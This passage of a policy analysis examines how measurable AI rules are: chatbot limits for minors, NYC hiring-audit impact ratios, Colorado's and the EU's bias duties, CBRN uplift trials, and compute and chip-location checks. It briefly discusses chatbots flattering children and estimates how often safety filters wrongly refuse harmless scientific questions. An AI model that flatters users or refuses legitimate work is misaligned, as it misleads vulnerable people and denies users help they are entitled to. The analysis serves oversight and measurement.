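Adam's Law limits time more directly, by default allowing a child to use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits. They reduce exposure, but they are a crude proxy for harm because they apply equally to algebra help and flattery. The trade group TechNet raised this problem on behalf of 17-year-olds who use general-purpose assistants for schoolwork. The daily limit also applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's. Adults have no such limit, although some of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide concern adults.

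The same law made the reminders less specific. TechNet had complained that SB 243's three-hour interval would overlap with a new duty to repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions". The legislature resolved the overlap by deleting the three-hour rule and keeping "periodically". Without a set interval, a prosecutor counting violations can't determine how many notices a company has missed. The deletion also appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duty starts, so California may not require regular reminders for minors during that gap.

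Differences between state rules could at least show whether reminders change behaviour. Some states require them every hour and others every three hours, so researchers with access to companies' records could compare how long teenagers keep talking under each rule. Such a study would be fairly cheap, but it would measure only conversation length. Researchers would have to test the chatbots' replies to find out whether they had become less sycophantic.

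## Rules on bias

Krishnan's list also includes bias. Lawmakers have tried two ways to regulate it, a numerical requirement and a broad duty. New York City requires employers to publish a simple ratio, but few seem to do so. Colorado passed a duty of reasonable care, then repealed it before it took effect.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor must test for "disparate impact" on groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. City rules issued in 2023 specified how to calculate that impact.

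The main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If it selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination, though the agency that uses the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

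The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. Selecting 2 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men also gives 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. Even if the software gave everyone the same 25% chance, two groups of ten would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 78% of the time. This would still happen more than a third of the time with 100 people in each group, and less than 1% of the time with 1,000 in each. A law that used 0.8 as a pass mark would therefore need a minimum number of applicants or an allowance for chance.

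New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to follow a process that produces a number, but it sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any particular action after a bad result, although they must still obey other discrimination laws. The department has not set a requirement for statistical significance either. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply fully with Local Law 144.

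Auditors have not even calculated that number consistently. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate, because the city lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city could fix this with one more sentence in its rules and a worked example.

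Missing data is a harder problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.8. Nobody recorded the sex of another 50 applicants. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, women would have done better than men. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case for each group. That case is unlikely, as they acknowledge, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The city forbids auditors to fill the gaps by guessing people's race or sex.

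If an employer has too little data, the auditor can use "test data" instead, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Some audits used random numbers as applicant scores. Random numbers favour no group in the long run, so such an audit provides no information about the software.

### Employers that published nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

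Many of these employers may not have been covered by the law, so the numbers don't prove that most were breaking it. The law applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, but not if it gives the interview 40% and the score 30%.

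Outsiders can't see these weights. An employer that has posted no audit may have no such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they aren't covered, or not to publish their audit results. A low ratio on a company's website could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline. But auditors told another research team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

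But some employers publish bad results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

One company told the Cornell researchers that it complied with the law by using such software only for jobs outside New York City. This might be an example of Krishnan's invisible graveyard, or the law might have protected New Yorkers from a biased tool. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true without an audit.

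In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out these bias audits.

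The gap between one problem and 17 resembles the disagreements among American nursing-home inspectors, but the wording of the law is probably not the main cause here. The city agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It would probably have found more of the 17 problems if it had worked more carefully.

The review would not have found employers that published nothing, because all 32 companies came from lists of those that had published an audit. The agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because most test complaints were misdirected. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations proactively or to study why it received so few complaints.

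A better formula for the ratio would do little about this. The city could instead require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short signed statement, even if the employer believes the law doesn't apply. The statement would name the software and say how much weight it carries, and inspectors could check a sample against employers' records. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, which would save researchers from searching hundreds of websites. With both, the city could count the employers that should have an audit but don't.

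### Why no single number settles fairness

Even with complete data, the impact ratio measures only one kind of fairness. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 of the first group and 20 of the second are qualified. The employer's software is equally accurate for both groups. In each group, 80% of the people it picks are qualified, and it picks 80% of the qualified people.

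| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People the software picks | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people among those picked | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Share of qualified people picked | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of unqualified people picked | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

An unqualified person in the first group is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified person in the second. The software selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the impact ratio is 0.4. A rejected applicant can cite both of these measures as evidence of unequal treatment, while the employer can cite two others that show equal treatment.

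Better engineering can reduce this conflict but can't remove it unless the software becomes perfect. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, a share *v* of those picked are qualified and the software picks a share *t* of the qualified, then it wrongly picks this share of the unqualified:

*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the example, *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. The results can't be equal unless the groups have the same share of qualified people or the software makes no mistakes. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in 2017. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theorem Guha and colleagues cite, proved a similar result for software that gives people scores. With the same two exceptions, scores can't both mean the same thing in every group and be equal on average for equally qualified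 people in different groups.

A law can still use a number despite these theorems. A legislature can choose one measure, say why it matters most and accept that the software will look unfair by others. If the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8, the employer in the example could comply by picking 40 people from the second group, at least half of them unqualified. Or the employer could pick 25 from the first group and turn away at least 25 qualified people.

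Lawmakers may find either drawback acceptable. They may also doubt the figures of 50 and 20, since records of who was "qualified" often come from managers who may have been biased. These are political judgements, and a numerical limit at least lets voters see them.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 did not specify a measure of bias. Companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Whichever measure a company used, a court could have asked whether it had looked for disparities and had a good reason for accepting those it found. But a small business would have struggled to know in advance how much checking was enough.

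Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten that the concept "doesn't really make sense in reference to modern language models". That is overstated when an employer uses a language model to rank applications, because an auditor can count which applicants the model picks, as with any other software. The objection is more convincing for the company that built the model, which may not know what decisions its customers will make with it.

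Lawmakers postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, but it never took effect. On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violated the right to free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

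A magistrate judge paused enforcement of the act in late April, HR Dive (2026) reported. The two sides had jointly requested the pause, so the judge didn't decide whether the act was unconstitutional. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, and Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

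The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) explains. Most of the remaining duties are about process. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people that it uses software in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the decision and the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

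Colorado's new law covers more uses of hiring software than New York City's does. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer that gave a score 30% of the weight could therefore avoid an audit in New York City but would owe applicants a notice in Colorado. Companies must keep records for three years, which would help an investigator check claims about how much the software mattered.

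Human review will be harder to check. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and access to the relevant evidence, and records can show all three. But the reviewer must also "not default to the system output". A reviewer who agreed with the software in 500 cases out of 500 would look suspicious, but the software might have been right every time. If the state required reviewers to overturn a set share of decisions, they would have to overturn some good ones.

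Colorado's attorney general must write detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft, published in August, includes detailed standards for human review and for when software "materially influences" a decision. The state has thus moved some of the detail from the courts to a regulator. The lawsuit may resume. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the agreement to pause it allows xAI to seek an injunction after the attorney general has finished the rules for the act or its successor.

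EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes the new law for exempting many industries and letting only the attorney general enforce it. Companies must still obey ordinary discrimination law, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that they can't use a contract to make someone else pay for their own discriminatory use of the software.

Colorado's original duty never applied to anyone, so it provides no evidence about whether a court could have enforced it. Illinois may provide some, because its Human Rights Act has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This ban is also open-ended, but it is part of an existing discrimination law. Courts have decided discrimination cases against employers for decades, so a company's lawyers can consult earlier rulings, which they could not do for Colorado's duty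 on AI developers.

### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover many of the same decisions, including hiring and lending. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. An inspector can easily check whether a provider examined its data for biases, but because the article sets no limit on the disparity between groups, experts could disagree about whether the provider did enough.

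The Act also addresses the lack of demographic data that weakened the audits in New York. Under strict conditions, it lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Providers may still be unable to get this data.

In May 2026, the month Colorado replaced its act, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties for hiring and lending until December 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects both changes to growing concern about overregulation. The EU kept its broad duty, however, so it may still find out how well such a duty works. Until the duties apply, the AI Act doesn't require the software's provider to check for bias, though a rejected applicant can still use Europe's older equality laws.

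### "Unbiased AI" in federal contracts

The Trump administration has objected to Colorado's approach partly on political grounds. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said states could not make companies put "woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology" into their products, according to MLex's *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law* (2026).

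The administration's own rule against bias is a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful when people ask for facts and ideologically neutral, which the order contrasts with favouring "dogmas such as DEI". If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

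xAI's complaint about Colorado would apply almost word for word to this order, although a government generally has more freedom to set terms when it is a customer than when it regulates everyone. The order also has the same measurement problem as Colorado's duty. A tester could ask a model for 200 essays on each side of a political dispute and count how many it agrees to write. If it wrote 190 for one side and 150 for the other, the ratio would be 0.79, just below four-fifths.

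Equal numbers are a reasonable test of neutrality on how high income tax should be, but a poor one on whether vaccines cause autism, because a truthful model should not treat the two sides of that dispute alike. The order's two principles can therefore conflict, much as the measures of fairness do. A tester has to decide which questions are matters of fact, and people with different politics often disagree about that.

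The order partly avoids this difficulty by letting vendors show compliance through documents, such as the standing instructions they give the model and the results of their own tests. An agency could go further by asking every vendor's model the same paired questions about policy, leaving out disputes over facts, and publishing the counts. That would give buyers a measure of one narrow kind of neutrality and let vendors know in advance how the agency would judge them.

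## Rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability

In Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan objects to weapons tests with the phrase "measurement delta vs pure capability advance". A score on a weapons test can indeed rise just because a model has become better at science, but that general progress can also be the source of the danger. A model that is better at all kinds of chemistry may for that reason be more useful to someone making a chemical weapon. A regulator therefore needs to know whether an improvement changes what people can do, wherever it came from.

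Capability is what a model can do by itself, such as answering chemistry questions. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools. Real-world risk also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, whether they could get the materials and how much damage they would do.

These quantities can change separately. Suppose a new model answers 90% of the questions and its predecessor answered 70%. People complete a laboratory task 12% of the time with either model, and 10% of the time with only the internet. Capability has risen by 20 points, but uplift is still two points. The number of extra successes also depends on how many people will attempt the task, which no test of a model can show. Two points of uplift would mean one extra success a year if 50 people attempted the task each year, and one every ten years if five did.

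### Which legal words a tester can use

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers CBRN weapons only if the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of such a weapon and the resulting incident meets the law's thresholds for casualties or damage. Some serious AI incidents have already fallen outside the definition. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is CBRN, including the risk of making attacks significantly easier for malicious actors or significantly more harmful.

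| Legal words | What a tester could establish | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (SB 53) | Nothing before a disaster; a count afterwards | Whether a disaster of this size is "foreseeable" |
| "Expert-level assistance" (SB 53) | Whether specialists rate the model's help as highly as an expert's | Which experts, and on which tasks |
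| Information available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form" (SB 53) | Whether people can find it without AI | How similar it has to be |
| "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" (EU Code) | How much more often people succeed with the model | How large an increase is significant |
| "Measurable" risk tiers (EU Code) | Whether the model has reached a tier that the company defined | Where the company should have set the tier |
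| "Acceptable" risk (EU Code) | Nothing directly | Nearly everything |

The vague words matter less in SB 53 than they would in a ban, because releasing a model that carries a catastrophic risk does not by itself break the law. The definition mainly determines what developers must assess and report. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law also creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

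The Code goes further by requiring each signatory to define measurable tiers of CBRN capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. But each company sets its own tiers. The European Commission (2025) left numerical performance indicators out of the Code's third draft and told companies not to expect any in the final version.

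SB 53 partly addresses Krishnan's point by specifying a comparison. In AGORA's copy of the law, a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. A rule that says only "uplift" lets the company choose the comparison, which can make a large difference. If people succeed 5% of the time with the internet, 9% with last year's models and 10% with a new one, the new model adds five points compared with the internet but only one compared with last year's models.

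The comparison also covers only information. A model might use only public facts, but collect them in one place, correct a user's mistakes and explain what to do next. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that help is available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form".

The EU's Code also compares new models with older ones, but to decide whether a company can skip outside evaluation and some other work. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on simple tests of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A model that has learned more chemistry may therefore lose the exemption even if it is no more dangerous. The test is crude, but this use of it is sensible because a high score leads only to closer evaluation.

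### Questions, plans and laboratory work

Question sets are the cheapest tests and the easiest to repeat. They once gave companies a fairly simple way to rule out danger, since a model that knew much less than specialists was unlikely to replace them. By early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A high score doesn't prove that a model would help an untrained person, but it removes the earlier reason for thinking the model safe.

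Testers can also ask people or models to write a plan, which specialists then grade. This is closer to the real concern, but someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In a controlled trial, researchers give some people access to a model, give others only the internet and compare the two groups' results. RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI published trials of written work in 2024, and Anthropic ran its own in 2025 and 2026.

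Two other trials came out in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with models, compared with only the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
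| RAND, 2024 | 36 people, from novices to experts | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Written answers about biological threats | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of about 8 to 10 | Attack plans | Scores about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
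| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed the main sequence, against 6.6% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with PhDs | Attack plans | Average score of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37; no plan fully workable |

All these trials concern biology, so they are little help in setting a threshold for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

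The two February studies used models from about the same period and reached very different results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The blog post *Novice Uplift* points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably reflects a statistical adjustment.) Ten people without science backgrounds did most of the written tests, alternately with and without models. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

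Hong and colleagues found much less benefit from AI in laboratory work. Their participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people in that group completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

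The models may still have helped with individual steps. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

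This supports Krishnan's suspicion that a written test can greatly overstate added danger, but the laboratory result isn't necessarily the true figure. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. A determined person might learn to use the models better, and any test can miss some of what a model can do. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so it couldn't measure whether models help with either.

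### Why a trial needs so many people

Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with the internet and a model would raise that to 10%. The model has doubled the number of people who succeed, which a regulator would probably want to know. By the usual convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the two success rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs about this many people:

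7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

| Success with the internet | Success with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Trials are therefore least informative about rare successes, even though one success could be enough for a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues planned for a case similar to the first row. They assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with 430 people per group would have needed more than five times as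 many participants.

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR. METR estimates the cost of one well-known set of biology questions at $2.9 million, and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Time is a bigger problem, because companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, and the results came out six months after it ended.

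METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Companies could pay for the large trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Joint trials can make it hard to show that a particular company broke a rule, though. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between three companies' models, which is realistic but makes it impossible to say how much any one model helped. A regulator could still use such a result to set policy, but evidence against one company would require a separate group of participants for each model.

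### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Companies have dealt with weak evidence by adding safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than only when they can prove it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model had crossed its CBRN threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to the decision. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

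The laboratory trial shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. A regulator who had to prove that the models helped at all would fail, because the range includes 1. A company that had to rule out a doubling would also fail, because the range includes 2, though it could rule out a tripling. With the same data, the company could therefore release its model without safeguards under the first rule but would have to add them under the second.

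A "cannot rule out" threshold can be easier to enforce. Suppose a company's framework promises stronger safeguards "if a model provides significant uplift". To prove a breach, California's Attorney General would have to show that the uplift was significant, perhaps with a trial that takes a year. If the framework instead promises the safeguards unless a named test has ruled out a doubling of success, the Attorney General can request the records of the test result and check them against the records of which safeguards were in place.

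Much of this advantage disappears if the company also decides what counts as ruling a danger out. Under SB 53, a false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. With evidence this uncertain, many conclusions are reasonable. A company can also leave details out of what it publishes to protect public safety or national security, though it must keep the full version for five years. It can change its threshold as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

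The EU's Code has a similar test. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies will often need to use state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones have "conclusively ruled out" the risk, but the text doesn't define how much evidence is conclusive.

The threshold may also stop distinguishing between models. If the best models already beat specialists on written tests, and trials are too slow to measure uplift before release, a company can't rule out uplift for almost any new frontier model. A lawmaker could then require CBRN safeguards on all of them. The regulator would have to check whether the safeguards work, which is easier to test than uplift. Specialists could try to get past them for a set number of hours, as in other red-teaming.

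### Whether a bad result would make anyone stop

According to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, companies usually promise that if a safeguard isn't ready when they need it, they will halt further development of the model's abilities until it is in place. Critics doubt that a test result would lead any company to do this.

Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argued against the third draft of the EU's Code, which suggested assessing risks during training, for example each time effective computing power had grown two- to four-fold. Its example is a student who built a nuclear fusor, a small device that is not especially dangerous, in his kitchen with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated quiz could show that a half-trained model knows a lot about fusors, but developers would expect that and carry on. A trial with real people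 at every milestone would be far too slow. Testers could have 100 copies of the model plan the project and order the parts, but someone would then have to decide whether six successes are enough to stop training, or 60.

The criticism is right that a quiz score would rarely justify a halt, but it is less persuasive as an objection to having milestones, because a simple test can be useful if it leads to a better one. The final Code works roughly this way. Companies choose and justify their own trigger points, run "lighter-touch" tests at them, and investigate further if the results warrant it.

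The Code still doesn't give the number of successes that should stop training. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must take "appropriate measures" before proceeding, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model or withholding it. Given those options, a company will usually prefer to add safeguards and continue. To create a real duty to stop, drafters would need to require the company to write down, before training begins, the result that would stop it. Even an arbitrary figure, such as 20 successes out of 100, would make it possible to check later whether the company had kept its promise.

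### Who pays for a false alarm

A company that adds CBRN safeguards to a model that never needed them pays for the filters and may lose customers. The filters also sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists and students. Suppose people send a model a million biology questions a day, ten of them from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop nine dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones each day.

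Blocking those 5,000 questions could still be justified, since one of the nine might have led to mass deaths. But some of the 5,000 may have come from people working on vaccines, and nobody will count the treatments delayed as a result. These uncounted delays are a fairly direct example of Krishnan's invisible graveyard.

Waiting for proof shifts the risk to people who could be killed or injured in an attack and who have no say in the company's decision. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating. This argument is especially strong here because a trial large enough to detect a small increase in successful attacks may never take place. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because early use gives them time to reduce false alarms.

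A law could reveal at least some of the false alarms. A regulator could collect 1,000 ordinary questions from working biologists, put them to each company's model and publish the share it refused. Two competent testers should get similar results, and the published figure would give companies a reason to improve their filters. The law could also require a way for scientists to prove who they are and get fuller access, which the EU's Code lists as a possible safeguard.

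None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filters and the company can't add better ones later. METR's case for releasing a model first and checking it with periodic trials applies only when the company can still tighten the safeguards. Drafters therefore have a stronger reason to require a completed trial before an open model is released, even though this would delay models that many researchers use for free.

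## Rules on where AI chips are and what they are used for

Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, but training a frontier model takes thousands of physical chips, which a government can count and inspect. "Chip observability" can mean any of four things a government might want: to know how much computing went into a model, to know where a chip is, to know what work the chip does, or to be able to restrict it. The hardware locks that Krishnan asked about are only the last of these.

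| Demand | Measurable (1 = most) | Intrusive (1 = least) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the computing used in training | 1 | 1 | Companies can count it from their own logs, and the total reveals little about the model |
| Confirm where a chip is | 2 | 2 | Signal delays limit how far away it can be, without showing what it computes |
| Learn what work a chip does | 4 | 3 | The methods are unfinished, and inspectors might see secret code or data |
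| Restrict what a chip can do | 3 | 4 | Testers can see whether a lock works but can't prove that nobody can break it, and whoever controls it could stop a business |

### Counting the computing in a training run

Compute thresholds, such as SB 53's 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>, are the most exact triggers in current AI law. Engineers usually estimate the total as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

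6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is 4% below California's threshold and almost ten times the EU's.

Two engineers with the company's logs should get nearly the same total, but outsiders have to work from rougher evidence. Suppose they learn that the company ran 20,000 chips for 139 days, and that each chip can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so the outsiders have to guess the chips' average speed as a share of the maximum. A guess of 35% gives 8.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a guess of 45% gives 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so they can't tell whether SB 53 covers the model. If the run were ten times as large, either guess would show that it does.

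The formula also covers only the initial training. SB 53 requires developers to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too, so this model would cross the threshold if that later training used just over 4% as much computing as the initial training. Drafters should also specify whether to count failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

Even a perfect count of training operations can miss a capable model, because a company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens this way would take only 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold, yet the small model might acquire much of the larger one's skill.

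The count also leaves out the computing a model does when it is used. A 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it writes. If it writes 10 million tokens on a problem instead of 1,000, it uses 10,000 times as much computing and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training total stays the same.

Thresholds also go out of date, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing. A compute threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding which companies must file a safety framework, but poor for deciding which models are dangerous. The Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold, which reduces the problem.

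### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location matters mainly because the United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, each leg takes at most 5 milliseconds, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

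That distance is a maximum, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. A chip in the next building could take 10 milliseconds to respond too. Its operator can add delay to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, as long as no other device has the key. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator might use 1,500 km as the maximum instead.

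The value of the result depends on where the server is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a 10-millisecond response to a server in Singapore rules out a move to China. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a response to a server there would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds, which leaves little time for equipment delays. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. But the regulator has to know where each server really is, and nobody with a reason to cheat should control it.

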